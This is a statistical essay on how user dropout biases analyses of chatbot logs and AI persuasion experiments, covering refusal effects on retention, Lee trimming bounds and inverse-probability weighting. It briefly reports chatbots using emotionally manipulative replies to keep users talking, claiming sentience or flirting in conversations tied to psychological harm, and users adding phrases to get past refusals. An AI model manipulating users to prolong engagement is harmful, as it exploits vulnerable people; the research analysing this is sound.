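| GPT-4o-mini (WildChat, risky) | −4.9 | −11.5 to 1.8 |
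| Koala-13b (LMSYS) | −3.1 | −6.4 to 0.2 |
| GPT-4o (WildChat, risky) | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini (WildChat, general) | −1.0 | −2.4 to 0.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini (WildChat, risky) | −0.2 | −0.7 to 0.3 |
| Llama-13b (LMSYS) | 0.3 | −1.2 to 1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (WildChat, risky) | 8.2 | −5.9 to 22.2 |

In seven of the 13 groups, refusals significantly reduced the share of users who wrote again, by about 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six, the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Kireyev filled the sample for the "risky" groups with flagged prompts and drew the "general" groups from ordinary traffic, but analyzed only the flagged part of both. For GPT-4o, the share fell by 7.6 points in one sample and 2.9 in the other, so the effect seems to depend on the users as well as the model.

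#### The assumption, and Rosenbaum's gamma

These estimates are causal only if the matching captures everything relevant about the prompt, an assumption called *selection on observables*. The method also needs overlap, meaning that a prompt could have led to either a refusal or an answer. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of risky prompts, often so predictably that there were few comparable answers, and Kireyev excluded it for lack of precision.

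The assumption could fail if, for example, some users add a phrase that gets the model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse, and the recorded content doesn't include that phrase. If those users are also more persistent than most, persistent users would be overrepresented among the people who got answers, and refusals would seem to drive away more users than they really do. If the phrase made the model more likely to refuse, refusals would seem to drive away fewer users than they really do.

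*Rosenbaum's gamma*, written Γ and named after the statistician Paul Rosenbaum, measures how strong a hidden factor would have to be to overturn a result. Suppose similar prompts are paired so that one in each pair was refused and the other answered. If no hidden factor affects which one is refused, both prompts were equally likely to be refused, and Γ is 1. If Γ is 3, a hidden factor could make the odds of refusal up to three times as high for one prompt as for the other, giving that prompt up to a 75% chance of being the one refused.

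Suppose there are 100 pairs in which exactly one of the two users wrote again, and in 70 of them it was the user who got an answer. With Γ at 1, chance would produce about 50, so 70 is strong evidence that refusals drive people away. With Γ at 2, a hidden factor that steered refusals towards people who were about to leave anyway could produce about 67 even if refusals had no effect, so 70 would not be surprising. The result stops being statistically significant at a Γ of roughly 1.5, and researchers report this value. A high value shows that a weak hidden factor couldn't explain the result, but it doesn't rule out hidden factors altogether.

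Kireyev treats a tipping point of 3 or more as strong, and six of the 13 groups reach it. But two of the six, Koala-13b and GPT-4o-mini on general traffic, don't have significant main estimates. Their high tipping points come from a cruder comparison that matched prompts only on risk, so a request for malicious code could be paired with a medical exam question. For GPT-4o-mini, that comparison gave a loss of 13.1 points and a tipping point of 4.9, but adjusting for the prompts' content reduced the loss to 1.0. Differences in what people had asked for therefore explained most of the loss, despite the high tipping point. Of the seven groups with significant main estimates, three reach the threshold of 3 when the pairs also match on content.

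#### Persistent users and other exceptions

GPT-3.5 Turbo is the exception, since refusals seemed to make its users *more* likely to write again. After a refusal, 41% of their messages were empty, which made the model try again and often produce what it had just refused. Of the rest, 78% repeated or escalated the request. Many people had submitted the same prompt repeatedly, so Kireyev treated conversations from the same IP address as related. This widened the confidence interval enough to include zero. When the comparison used only pairs from different addresses, the estimate fell from 8.2 to 1.9.

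Llama-13b had no safety training, and its users showed no sign of leaving after refusals. That would fit with trained refusals causing the effect, but Llama-13b is only one model. When a different AI judge labelled the refusals, Llama-13b showed a small but statistically significant loss of 2.4 points, and the loss for Vicuna-13b was no longer significant. The small estimates are therefore uncertain, but the estimates for the three GPT-4 versions stayed large under both judges.

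Users who continue also write different things after a refusal than after an answer. Across the 13 groups, users repeated or rephrased the request in 58% of the non-empty messages after a refusal, and tried to trick or pressure the model into answering in another 20%. After an answer, they used tricks or pressure in only 6.5%. A classifier that detects opinions would therefore receive quite different messages in the two cases, even if the same people had written them.

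#### How much false persuasion this could create

Kireyev measured whether people stayed, not what they believed. The study therefore supports only the part of the two-reply example about replies changing how many people write again. It can't show whether those who leave hold different views on a political question. Two answers about a road charge also differ less than an answer and a refusal, and the users of these research services were often testing the models.

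The losses are nevertheless big enough to matter. Suppose 40% of both firm and wavering users write again after reply X, close to the rate in *Worth the Wait?*, and all the extra departures after reply Y are firm users. If Y loses 2.9 percentage points more users than X, agreement among continuers rises from 40% to 41.6%, although nobody has changed their mind. If it loses 17.4 points more, agreement rises to 55%. For comparison, in the survey experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot conversation raised support for a policy by about 5 points, measured a month later. The false effect disappears if firm and wavering users leave at the same rate, so its real size depends on how the departures divide between the two groups, which RAW didn't measure.

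An analyst who can still run the model that produced the logs could rely less on matching. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) suggests sending the model each logged prompt several more times and counting how often the reply has the feature being studied. For refusals, this estimates how likely the model is to refuse that exact wording, including any phrase a content measure would miss. That would make the estimated effect of refusals on whether users stay more credible.

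### Harm that users have to mention

Sharma and colleagues found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of 1.5 million Claude conversations (roughly 720) and distorted actions in 0.018% (roughly 270), counting only cases that users' own words revealed. A user is counted in the second figure only if they act on the chatbot's advice, regret it or see that it went against their values, and then return to say so. The team analysed single transcripts, so a complaint in a new conversation would be hard to connect to the original advice.

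Stopping is also informative when the harm itself causes a user to leave, as it can. A man who sends his sister an angry AI-written message and loses her friendship over it may well never open the chatbot again. People who never notice that anything went wrong don't report it either. If one affected user in ten wrote something that revealed the problem, the true rate of distorted beliefs would be 0.48%. The confidence interval for the measured rate, 0.045% to 0.052%, doesn't account for this underreporting because it covers only random error from sampling conversations.

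Missing reports make the figures lower bounds, as the researchers acknowledge, but only if there are few false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flagged one conversation in 2,000 would produce a rate of 0.05% even if nobody's beliefs had been distorted. The team reduced this risk by looking for actual distortion only in conversations already rated as having moderate or severe potential for it. Unreported cases probably far outnumber false alarms, though nobody has measured either.

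Comparisons between groups are harder to interpret than the totals. Among conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion, signs of actual distortion were more common when users were emotionally attached to the chatbot or treated it as an authority. These users may be easier to harm, as the researchers expected. But attached users are also more likely to come back and tell the chatbot how things turned out. If attached users who were harmed were three times as likely to report it as other harmed users, harm would appear three times as common among them even if the real rates were equal.

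### Does a message prolong a conversation?

Other studies use the length of a conversation as the outcome. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the chat histories of 19 people who had experienced psychological harm from chatbots, a total of 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067. The researchers used a language model to mark each message for 28 features, such as expressions of romantic interest and claims by the chatbot to be sentient.

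Moore and colleagues found that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Claims of sentience were also associated with longer conversations. Such messages may keep people writing. Alternatively, people who are already attached to a chatbot may both flirt with it and talk to it for hours, or long conversations may leave more time for romance to develop. The researchers mostly present the finding as a correlation, but they conclude that relational themes "promoted extremely long conversations", which is a stronger claim than the data support.

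The way they calculated the result makes the last explanation especially hard to rule out. For each feature, they fitted the equation

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (feature present) + β₂ × (fraction of the conversation completed) + error.

If a regression predicting the number of messages remaining includes the fraction of the conversation completed, to compare messages at similar points, it mostly compares long conversations with short ones. When a fraction f of a conversation with N messages is over, N(1 − f) messages remain, so among messages at the same fraction, the number remaining depends only on N. The regression therefore doesn't show whether more messages followed once the feature appeared.

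Suppose romantic messages never prolong a conversation but appear only after the first 50 messages. A 20-message conversation will contain none, while a 200-message conversation may contain several. At the three-quarter mark, the short conversation has 5 messages left and the long one has 50. A regression of remaining messages on romantic messages will therefore show a positive association, even though the romantic messages had no effect on length.

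A better comparison would take all the conversations that reached, say, message 60 and check whether those with a romantic message at that point went on longer than the others. This removes the problem of long conversations having more time for romance, but people who are already attached would still be more likely to express romantic interest and to keep talking. The small sample makes it difficult to separate the influence of prior attachment from any effect of the romantic messages themselves, especially since one participant's conversations contain almost a third of all the messages.

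A chatbot's messages could plausibly keep people writing. Kireyev cites experiments by Julian De Freitas and colleagues in which emotionally manipulative replies to a user's goodbye made people stay longer. If romantic messages do the same, a later change of view is more likely to appear in the log. An analyst could then find more changed minds after romantic conversations simply because those users kept writing.

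### Stretching conversations to the same length

To see how views develop, researchers have to combine conversations of different lengths. One common method is to divide each turn's number by the total number of turns, so that every conversation runs from 0 to 1. Aldayel and Alokaili (2025), in *EMBRACE*, did this with conversations of two to seven turns, some with chatbots and some with people. Users in that study tended to agree or take a neutral position late in a conversation. They disagreed earlier with people than with chatbots, which the researchers interpret as a sign that people are more assertive with other humans.

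Dividing a turn's number by the total number of turns can misrepresent when disagreement occurs. The total depends on when the user stops, and users may stop because of the view they have just expressed. Suppose two people both disagree at turn 2. One leaves immediately, so her disagreement comes at 2/2 = 1.0, the very end. The other argues until turn 6, so his comes at 2/6 = 0.33. If people who disagree with a chatbot give up while people who disagree with a human carry on arguing, disagreement will appear to come later with chatbots even if it doesn't.

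Rescaling can also create an apparent change over time. Suppose ten people have two-turn conversations and agree with the chatbot throughout, and another ten have six-turn conversations and disagree throughout. Between 0 and 0.4 on the rescaled axis, the data include only the first two turns of each long conversation, so every recorded stance is disagreement. At 0.5, the first turn of each short conversation coincides with the third turn of each long one, and half of the recorded stances are agreement. The graph seems to show people moving toward the chatbot's position, although nobody changed their stance.

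Counting turns from the start avoids using information about when people will leave. Jiang and colleagues did this in their debate experiment and found that people changed their position less often as the debate went on, and rarely after turn 21. But participants could leave after ten minutes and five messages, so those still debating at turn 21 were an unusual group. The decline may mean that people settle into a view, or that the more persuadable participants had already left and those who remained had been stubborn from the beginning. To tell the difference, an analyst would have to follow the same people from turn to turn and check whether those who stayed to turn 21 had changed their minds as often as everyone else in the first few turns.

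## What dropout in persuasion experiments shows, and how far trimming bounds reach

Experiments on AI persuasion provide some of the information missing from conversation logs. Researchers ask participants for their views before the conversation and assign each person to a condition, so they know the starting views and condition of anyone who drops out. They don't learn what those people ended up believing, but they can put limits on how much those missing answers could change the results.

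### Who leaves

Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran one experiment in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and another after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they believed a statement of their own view of the event, and the main analysis covered those whose view was conspiratorial. Half the participants then talked to a chatbot that argued against conspiracy theories about the event. A quarter debated with a chatbot whether cats or dogs make better companions, and a quarter read a list of facts about the event.

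In the Trump experiment, 32 people (roughly 8%) left the debunking dialogue, 3 (roughly 2%) left the pet debate and nobody left the fact list. The debunking group was twice as large as either of the others, so the rates differ a little less than the counts. In the Kirk experiment, the corresponding numbers were 28 (roughly 3%), 12 (roughly 2%) and 3 (roughly 1%). The second chatbot ran on a newer model with tidier instructions, and the news was different, so it's hard to say why a smaller share of people left the debunking dialogue that time.

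People who dropped out were much like everyone else in demographics and initial beliefs, except that those in the Trump experiment trusted AI slightly more. This is only mildly reassuring, because with 35 dropouts in one experiment and 43 in the other, only large differences would show up. Two people who start with the same belief can also react quite differently to the same argument.

People may drop out more because of the effort of a conversation than because of the argument. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) compared a debunking dialogue with a single AI-written message against the participant's conspiracy theory. The dialogue lost 5.1% of its participants (18 people), the single message lost 0.8% (3 people), and a chat about an unrelated topic lost 2.4% (5 people). These counts are small, but the gap between the dialogue and the single message is too large to attribute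 to chance. Both argued against the same kind of belief, so the argument alone didn't drive many people away.

Dropout differed between AI and human persuaders in two of the four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, and in both, the chatbots lost fewer participants. Across the four experiments, between 3.5% and 5.0% of participants left without giving a final answer. Slow replies don't seem to explain the difference. The elite competitive debaters among the human persuaders took about 95 seconds on average to write each reply, but when the researchers slowed the AI to the same pace and shortened its messages, its conversations still lasted 6.4 turns on average, compared with 6.5 for the unrestricted AI and 4.7 for debaters the researchers had coached.

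Some experiments also record the page on which people quit. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 6.3% of the control group left, compared with 8.2% and 8.1% of the two groups who saw a card disclosing that the chatbot would try to persuade them. Of the 1,025 people who reached the card, 5 left while it was on screen and another 10 left before the chat began. The card therefore put off very few people immediately, which the overall dropout rates alone don't show.

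### What a p-value of 0.064 can't show

The heaviest losses came in *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), in which people in Britain talked aloud with GPT-4o about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The chatbot argued for one side or the other, or had no assigned position, while a control group just recorded their own thoughts. Of the 870 people who passed the first attention check, the analysis included 616, a loss of about 29%. Most of the missing people dropped out, but the researchers excluded some, for instance because the chatbot never received a reply from them.

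A test for differences in dropout between the four conditions gave p = 0.064. Frantzi and colleagues took this result, along with signs of technical problems, to mean that dropout was largely random.

The p-value doesn't support that conclusion. If dropout were unrelated to condition, chance would produce differences at least this large only about 6% of the time, so the result is some evidence of a real difference. The test could also have missed a sizeable difference. With about 217 people per condition and 29% dropout, a comparison of two conditions would have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 12 percentage points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

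The final groups had 164 people in the control condition, 164 with the chatbot that had no assigned position, 151 with the chatbot that said feminism had not gone far enough, and 137 with the one that said it had gone too far. If the original 870 people had been split evenly, dropout would have ranged from 25% to 37%. But differences that large would have given a p-value of about 0.01, so the groups can't have been quite equal at the start, and the real gap in dropout was probably smaller.

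The timing of the dropout is better evidence of whether the chatbot's position caused it. Of the 254 missing people, 107 never opened the voice application and 92 opened it but had no conversation. The three chatbots were identical up to that point and opened with the same line, so these people can't have been reacting to the chatbot's position. The remaining missing people, about 55 or 6% of the 870, started a conversation and could have left because of what the chatbot argued. That limits the possible bias but doesn't remove it, since the two smallest groups were the ones whose chatbot took a side.

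*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) also reports a p-value of 0.064 for dropout. In its second study, 7.9% of people who got no warning about AI persuasion dropped out, compared with 10.3% of those who got a general warning and 11.6% of those who got a specific one. The researchers repeated their analysis without the specific-warning group and got nearly the same result. This check is more informative than the p-value alone, but it doesn't address the smaller gap between the other two groups.

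### Four kinds of people

A comparison of dropout rates can't settle the matter anyway, because the bias depends on who leaves. Suppose researchers randomly give people either a neutral explanation of the road charge or a one-sided argument for it. Everyone belongs to one of four groups:

- *always-stayers*, who would stay after either one;
- people who would stay after the explanation but leave after the argument;
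- people who would stay after the argument but leave after the explanation;
- people who would leave after either one.

Statisticians call these groups *principal strata*. A person's group doesn't depend on which reply they get, so random assignment puts about the same share of each group in both conditions. But each person gets only one reply, so researchers usually can't tell which group someone is in. A person who stayed after the explanation could be an always-stayer or someone the argument would have driven away.

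Always-stayers are people who would give a final view whichever condition they were assigned to. A simple comparison of everyone who stayed also includes, in each condition, people who would have dropped out of the other one.

### Lee's trimming bounds

In 2009 the economist David Lee published a way to bound the effect on always-stayers. He was studying the effect of job training on wages, which are missing for anyone without a job.

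The method needs random assignment and *monotonicity*, the assumption that switching from one condition to the other can make some people leave or make some people stay, but not both. In the road-charge example, this means the one-sided argument may cause some people to leave but never keeps anyone who would have left after the neutral explanation, so the third group is empty.

Suppose each condition has 1,000 people, and 900 stay after the explanation but only 800 after the argument. The calculation goes as follows.

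1. Since nobody stays only because of the argument, the 800 who stayed after it are all always-stayers.
2. Since assignment was random, about 800 of the people who got the explanation are always-stayers too.
3. But 900 people stayed after the explanation, so 100 of them would have left after the argument. Their share is 1 − 0.80/0.90 = 11.1%.
4. Nobody knows which 100 these are. At one extreme they have the lowest support for the charge of all 900, and at the other extreme the highest.
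5. Removing the lowest 100 and then, separately, the highest 100 gives the highest and lowest averages that the 800 always-stayers could have.

Suppose 900 people stayed after the explanation, and 300 of them rate their support for the charge at 30, 300 at 50 and 300 at 70, for an average of 50. Those who stayed after the argument average 56, so the simple comparison gives an effect of 6 points. If the analyst removes 100 of the people at 30, the average after the explanation rises to 52.5 and the effect falls to 3.5. If the analyst instead removes 100 of the people at 70, the average falls to 47.5 and the effect rises to 8.5. The bounds are 3.5 and 8.5 points, and the true effect on always-stayers lies between them, apart from sampling error.

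### What the bounds did to the results

Costello, Rabb and colleagues applied Lee's method to both of their experiments. The table shows the results for participants' belief in the conspiracy theory they had described. Negative numbers mean participants believed it less after the debunking dialogue than after the alternative.

| Comparison | Share trimmed | Simple difference | Lee bounds | 95% confidence interval |
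|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump, pet debate | 8.1% | −9.13 | −12.01 to −7.49 | −16.61 to −2.84 |
| Trump, fact list | 10.2% | −4.58 | −8.96 to −1.80 | −13.90 to 3.50 |
| Kirk, pet debate | 0.7% | −7.95 | −8.18 to −7.40 | −11.65 to −3.77 |
| Kirk, fact list | 2.4% | −6.15 | −7.55 to −5.58 | −10.92 to −2.25 |

All four pairs of bounds exclude zero, as do those for the other effects that the paper reports as significant. If monotonicity holds, selective dropout can't explain these differences by itself. Sampling error is a bigger problem. With a confidence interval that accounts for it, we can't rule out that the debunking dialogue did no better than a list of facts in the Trump experiment, though we still can in the Kirk experiment, which was larger and lost fewer people.

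The researchers could probably have narrowed these bounds by trimming people based on how much their belief changed instead of their final belief, because changes usually vary less. This is valid because the conversation can't affect a rating made before it. An analyst of logs can't do the same without a reliable measure of what users believed before the conversation.

Lee's method infers the direction of monotonicity from the retention rates, and that direction differed between the two experiments. The pet debate kept more people than the debunking dialogue in the Trump experiment and slightly fewer in the Kirk experiment. It seems more likely that in both experiments the debunking annoyed some people and the pet debate bored others, which would break the monotonicity assumption. This could do little harm in the Kirk experiment, because the two conditions kept 97.2% and 96.5% of the believers.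 Whatever made the others leave, at least 93.7% must have been always-stayers, who would have stayed in either condition.

The main result of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* also held, since AI's advantage over human persuaders stayed above zero across the bounds. The evidence is less secure in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), a trial of training against misinformation. The trial lost 91 of 840 people, most of them while they were reading the briefing pages, and disproportionately from the two conditions that taught strategies. One effect of 0.23 on the main measure had bounds of 0.05 and 0.43, but the confidence interval ran from −0.28 to 0.76. The original test hadn't found a significant effect either.

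Researchers can sometimes tighten Lee bounds by calculating them separately for groups of people with similar characteristics and then combining the results. The misinformation researchers couldn't do this because 86 of the 91 people who dropped out had withdrawn through the recruitment site Prolific, which hides the demographics of anyone who withdraws.

Dropout can be much worse than in these trials. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a workplace experiment on how people use AI. In the last task of a day-long training event, 36.6% of the control group and 55.2% of the treated group produced no document. To calculate trimming bounds, the researchers would have to trim 29% of the control group's documents.

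### Setting leavers' final view equal to their first

In their main analysis, Costello, Rabb and colleagues handled dropout more simply, by assuming that leavers ended with the belief they had started with. Costello, Pennycook and Rand used the same method as a check. In their second study, belief fell by 14.6 points on average after the debunking dialogue and by 1.4 points after the unrelated chat, a difference of 13.2. Adding the leavers with a change of zero gives

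14.6 × 0.949 − 1.4 × 0.976 = 12.5 points.

They describe this assumption as conservative, which is true if the debunking persuaded the leavers or had no effect on them, but not if it irritated them into believing the theory more strongly. This hardly matters because only 18 people left the dialogue. Participants started at about 80 on average, so even if all 18 had ended at 100, the estimate would fall by only about one more point.

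Researchers can carry a baseline forward for participants who drop out only if they measured one. When Costello, Rabb and colleagues resurveyed the Kirk participants about a later shooting at a church, they had no earlier ratings of beliefs about that event to use for people who didn't return. They reported Lee bounds, whose confidence intervals included zero.

In a log the problem applies to everyone. An analyst could treat the first message as a baseline, despite its weaknesses, but that would count every user who leaves as unmoved. In the invented population, 160 of the 480 topic raisers write again, and they shift by 4.25 points on average. Counting the other 320 as zeros gives 160 × 4.25 / 480 = 1.4 points, less than half the true average of 3.0. The same assumption barely changes the result when 5% of people leave, but it can badly distort it when two thirds do.

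### Leavers who had already answered

People who skipped the follow-up surveys had usually rated their beliefs right after the original conversation, so their reactions can be compared with those of people who returned, which is rarely possible. In the Trump experiment, the debunking dialogue immediately lowered belief by 9.1 points among people who later returned and 4.6 points among those who didn't, relative to the two alternatives pooled. In the Kirk experiment, the falls were 7.5 and 6.4 points.

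Neither gap is statistically significant, and skipping a survey weeks later isn't the same as closing a chat window. But the direction is worrying because studying only people who come back could overstate the effect. In the Trump experiment, the effect was 7.5 points among everyone who gave an immediate rating, and an estimate from returners alone would have been about a fifth too high.

Lee bounds would not have revealed this. Return rates were 58.7% after the debunking dialogue and 58.1% after the alternatives, so there was almost nothing to trim. The bounds would have been narrow and would have applied only to people who would return in either case.

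Researchers can at least avoid mistaking a change in who answers for a change in the effect. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the effect of AI persuasion fell from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 over five to ten months. The researchers calculated both figures using only the conversations of people who answered the later survey, so dropout didn't create the decline. The figures could still differ for people who never returned.

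### Trimming bounds in logs

An analyst of logs can use Lee's method if chance decided which reply each user got. This is true when a company randomly assigns users to two versions of its chatbot, and nearly true when the randomness in a model's output produces different replies to closely matched prompts. The analyst then treats the users who wrote again after each reply as the ones who stayed.

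The earlier example with replies X and Y shows how wide the bounds can get. After X, 800 of 1,000 users wrote again, and 320 of them expressed agreement with the road charge. After the blunter reply Y, 500 of 1,000 wrote again and 260 agreed, or 52%. If everyone who would write again after Y would also do so after X, the analyst has to trim 300 of the 800 users who wrote again after X. If those 300 all disagreed, agreement among the remaining 500 is 320, or 64%. If they all agreed, it is 20, or 4%. The effect of Y is therefore somewhere between −12 and +48 percentage points. That range includes the true effect of zero, but it would be of little use to the company.

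When monotonicity fails, the bounds can be narrow and wrong. In the other version of that example, 80% of users wrote again after each reply, because Y drove away some firm users but kept the same number of wavering users who would have left after X. Lee's method trims nobody and gives an effect of exactly 5 points, although neither reply changed anyone's view.

Persuasive replies could easily drive some users away and keep others talking. A one-sided argument for the road charge might make some opponents give up on the chatbot and provoke others, who would have ignored a neutral answer, into arguing back. Refusals raise a similar problem. Many users in Kireyev's study wrote again only to repeat their request, and they might have left satisfied if the model had answered it.

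Without monotonicity, the share of always-stayers is at least the sum of the two retention rates minus 100%. When each condition keeps 97% of its participants, that minimum is 94%, which is high enough for useful bounds. But if only about 40% of people write again after each of two replies, close to the rate in *Worth the Wait?*, there may be no one who would have written again whichever reply they received. In that case, the log would provide no information about the effect on always-stayers.

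Random assignment is just as necessary. If users' own wording determines which reply they get, the people who get one-sided replies may include more always-stayers, or always-stayers with different views, which would make the second step of the calculation fail. Worst-case bounds don't need random assignment, but they are usually wider.

Even when every assumption holds, the bounds may not contain the average effect for the people an analyst cares about. Suppose the company randomly gives half of the 480 topic raisers the usual reply in favour of the charge and the other half a plain list of facts that shifts nobody. Each half contains 40 uncommitted and 200 engaged users. As before, 30 of the uncommitted and 50 of the engaged write again after the favourable reply. After the list, 20 of the uncommitted and 50 of the engaged write again, and all 70 are always-stayers. The analyst trims 10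 of the 80 people who wrote again after the favourable reply and gets bounds of 3.7 and 4.6 points. These contain the true average effect for always-stayers, which is 3.7, but not the average for all topic raisers, which is 3.0.

Because experiments pay their participants, their dropout figures are a poor guide to how many people leave in ordinary use, or why. Participants in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* earned about £12 an hour and could end the conversation after two turns, yet half of the persuasive conversations about policy lasted 14 minutes or more. The paper notes that conversations this long would be hard to reproduce outside paid surveys. Someone who finds the chatbot preachy, or who is persuaded by its first reply, has a reason to continue and answer the final question if they will be paid at the end. An experiment therefore records the views of many people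 who would have disappeared from a log, and its always-stayers are a much broader group than the users who keep writing to a chatbot without pay.

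## Reweighting the conversations that were observed

Trimming bounds require random assignment, which most logs lack. An analyst who knows what kinds of user are missing can instead keep every user whose later view appears in the log and count the under-represented kinds more heavily. In the standard method, *inverse-probability weighting*, the analyst estimates each recorded person's chance of ending up in the data and counts that person as 1 divided by that chance. If one in four people of some kind end up in the data, each recorded person of that kind counts as four. Davidian (2017) traces the idea to a 1952 paper on surveys by Horvitz and Thompson. Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao developed it into a wider theory of missing data in 1994.

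*Informative Censoring* illustrates the arithmetic with 100 Covid-19 patients, 80 of whom leave hospital alive before day 30. Counting each of the 20 who remain as five patients brings the total back to 100. But the 80 went home because they had recovered, so giving all 20 the same weight treats recovered people as though they were as likely to die as people who have spent a month in hospital. The weights have to take account of how ill each patient was.

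### Topic weights and censoring weights

A user's later view appears in a log only if the user raises the topic and then writes again after a reply. The analyst therefore needs two weights. The *topic weight* is 1 divided by the user's chance of raising the topic. The *censoring weight* is 1 divided by the chance that someone who has raised it will write again. (Epidemiologists say that people who leave a study before its outcome are censored.)

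Suppose the company's records show which users are uncommitted and which are engaged.

| | Uncommitted | Engaged |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Topic raisers | 80 (1%) | 400 (20%) |
| Continuers | 60 (75%) | 100 (25%) |
| Topic weight | 100 | 5 |
| Censoring weight | 1.33 | 4 |
| Both weights multiplied | 133.3 | 20 |

The 160 continuers shift by 4.25 points on average. With the censoring weights, the 60 uncommitted continuers count as 80 people and the 100 engaged ones as 400, so the average becomes

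(80 × 8 + 400 × 2) / 480 = 3.0 points,

which is right for topic raisers. With both weights, the same 160 people count as 8,000 and 2,000, and the average becomes 6.8 points, which is right for all users. An analyst who wants the 0.144, the average influence on all users as they actually behave, needs only the censoring weights.

Here a user has to write again only once. If a later view appears only in the third message, the user has to write again twice, and the censoring weight becomes a product:

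censoring weight = ∏ 1 / P(writes again after reply t | still writing, H_t),

where ∏ means multiplying over all the replies up to the message that reveals the view, and H_t is the history so far, including everything the user and the chatbot have written. *Is inverse probability of censoring weighting a safer choice than per-protocol analysis* uses the same product for patients who may leave a trial between visits.

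The history matters because people's reasons for leaving can develop during the conversation. Suppose that 50 of the 100 engaged users who write a second message sound annoyed, and only 10 of those 50 write a third. Of the 50 who don't sound annoyed, 40 write a third. Each annoyed user who stays gets a weight of 1 / (0.25 × 0.2) = 20, and each of the other users who stay gets 1 / (0.25 × 0.8) = 5. Each group then represents 200 people, which adds up to the original 400. If the analyst ignored the annoyance and gave all 50 users who stayed a weight of 8, annoyed users would make up a fifth of the weighted total instead of half.

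Kim, Kennedy and Naimi (2020), in *Incremental Intervention Effects in Studies with Dropout and Many Timepoints*, state the two assumptions behind censoring weights. Later views must be missing at random given the recorded history, and everyone still taking part must have some chance of staying (overlap). Topic weights and all the refinements below need the same two assumptions. If either fails, the estimate can be wrong even when the arithmetic is correct.

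### How much precision the weights cost

When a few people stand for thousands, the estimate depends heavily on those few. The statistician Leslie Kish's *effective sample size* measures the loss:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

If all 480 topic raisers wrote again and the analyst used only topic weights, it would be

10,000² / (80 × 100² + 400 × 5²) = 123.

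The 480 people would give about as much precision as 123 people drawn at random from all users. For the 160 continuers with both weights, it is

10,000² / (60 × 133.3² + 100 × 20²) = 90.

With censoring weights alone it is 135, so estimating the average for topic raisers costs much less. (The formula is a rule of thumb, which works best when shifts vary about as much among heavily weighted people as among everyone else.)

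Analysts often respond by capping the largest weights. Capping them at 50 raises the effective sample size from 90 to 132, but it lowers the estimate for all users from 6.8 to 5.6, because the uncommitted now count as 3,000 people instead of 8,000. *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models* found the same trade-off in 1,000 simulated datasets, where capping made the estimates less variable but biased them.

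These problems can be worse in real data. *Observed Clinical and Operational Factors Are Associated with Biomarker Test Utilization* examines blood tests that doctors order for only some patients. For one heart marker, weighting raised the estimated positivity rate from 8.0% to 11.1% but reduced the effective sample size from 4,608 records to 1,363. Capping the top and bottom 1% of weights brought the rate back to 8.6%, undoing most of the correction. For another marker, 626 episodes had a model-estimated chance of measurement below 1%, and doctors had ordered the test in only three of them. Weighting therefore had to use three results, which may be atypical, to represent hundreds of untested episodes.

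Bonvini, McClean and colleagues (2021) argue in *Incremental causal effects* that a very imprecise estimate is appropriate in such cases, because it signals that the data contain little information about the question. They suggest estimating what would happen if everyone's odds of getting a treatment rose by some factor, instead of what would happen if everyone got it.

This works well for the road charge. If every user's odds of raising it doubled, about 2% of uncommitted users and 33% of engaged users would discuss it, and the average influence per user would rise from 0.144 to 0.26 points. Among users who raised the topic, the analyst would need to weight the uncommitted by only 1.98 and the engaged by 1.67. If all 480 wrote again, their effective sample size would be 478. A company deciding whether to suggest political topics a little more often may find this estimate more useful than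 the figure of 6.8.

### When the log doesn't show who is engaged

Companies don't usually record how settled people's political views are. Without that, the analyst knows only that 480 of 10,000 users raised the charge and that 160 of them wrote again, so everyone gets the same topic weight of 20.8 and the same censoring weight of 3. Equal weights leave the average at 4.25, which is too high for topic raisers and too low for all users. The effective sample size is still 160 out of 160, because it measures only how uneven the weights are. It therefore can't be used to detect weights that fail to correct the bias.

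Weighting on a partial clue to a user's type can leave most of the error in place. Suppose the log shows whether each user has ever asked about local politics, which is true of 80% of engaged users and 20% of uncommitted ones, and that within each type, having asked is unrelated to whether a user raises the charge or writes again. Weighting on the clue gives 3.8 points for topic raisers and 5.1 for all users. Although the clue sorts 80% of each type correctly, weighting on it removes only about a third of the error. Among users who never asked about local politics, 29% of continuers are engaged, compared with 6% overall, and the weights don't correct that imbalance.

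*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result in a case where the reweighted estimate could be checked against the full data. It examines tests of whether a language model's written reasoning reflects how the model reaches its answers, when those tests keep only the problems the model got right. The faithfulness score was 0.507 on all problems but about 0.58 on the ones the model got right. Weighting by the number of steps in a problem lowered the second score to 0.564, removing 23% of the gap, and a more flexible version removed 34%. No weight in the simpler version exceeded 3.83, so a check for extreme weights would not have revealed that most of the error remained.

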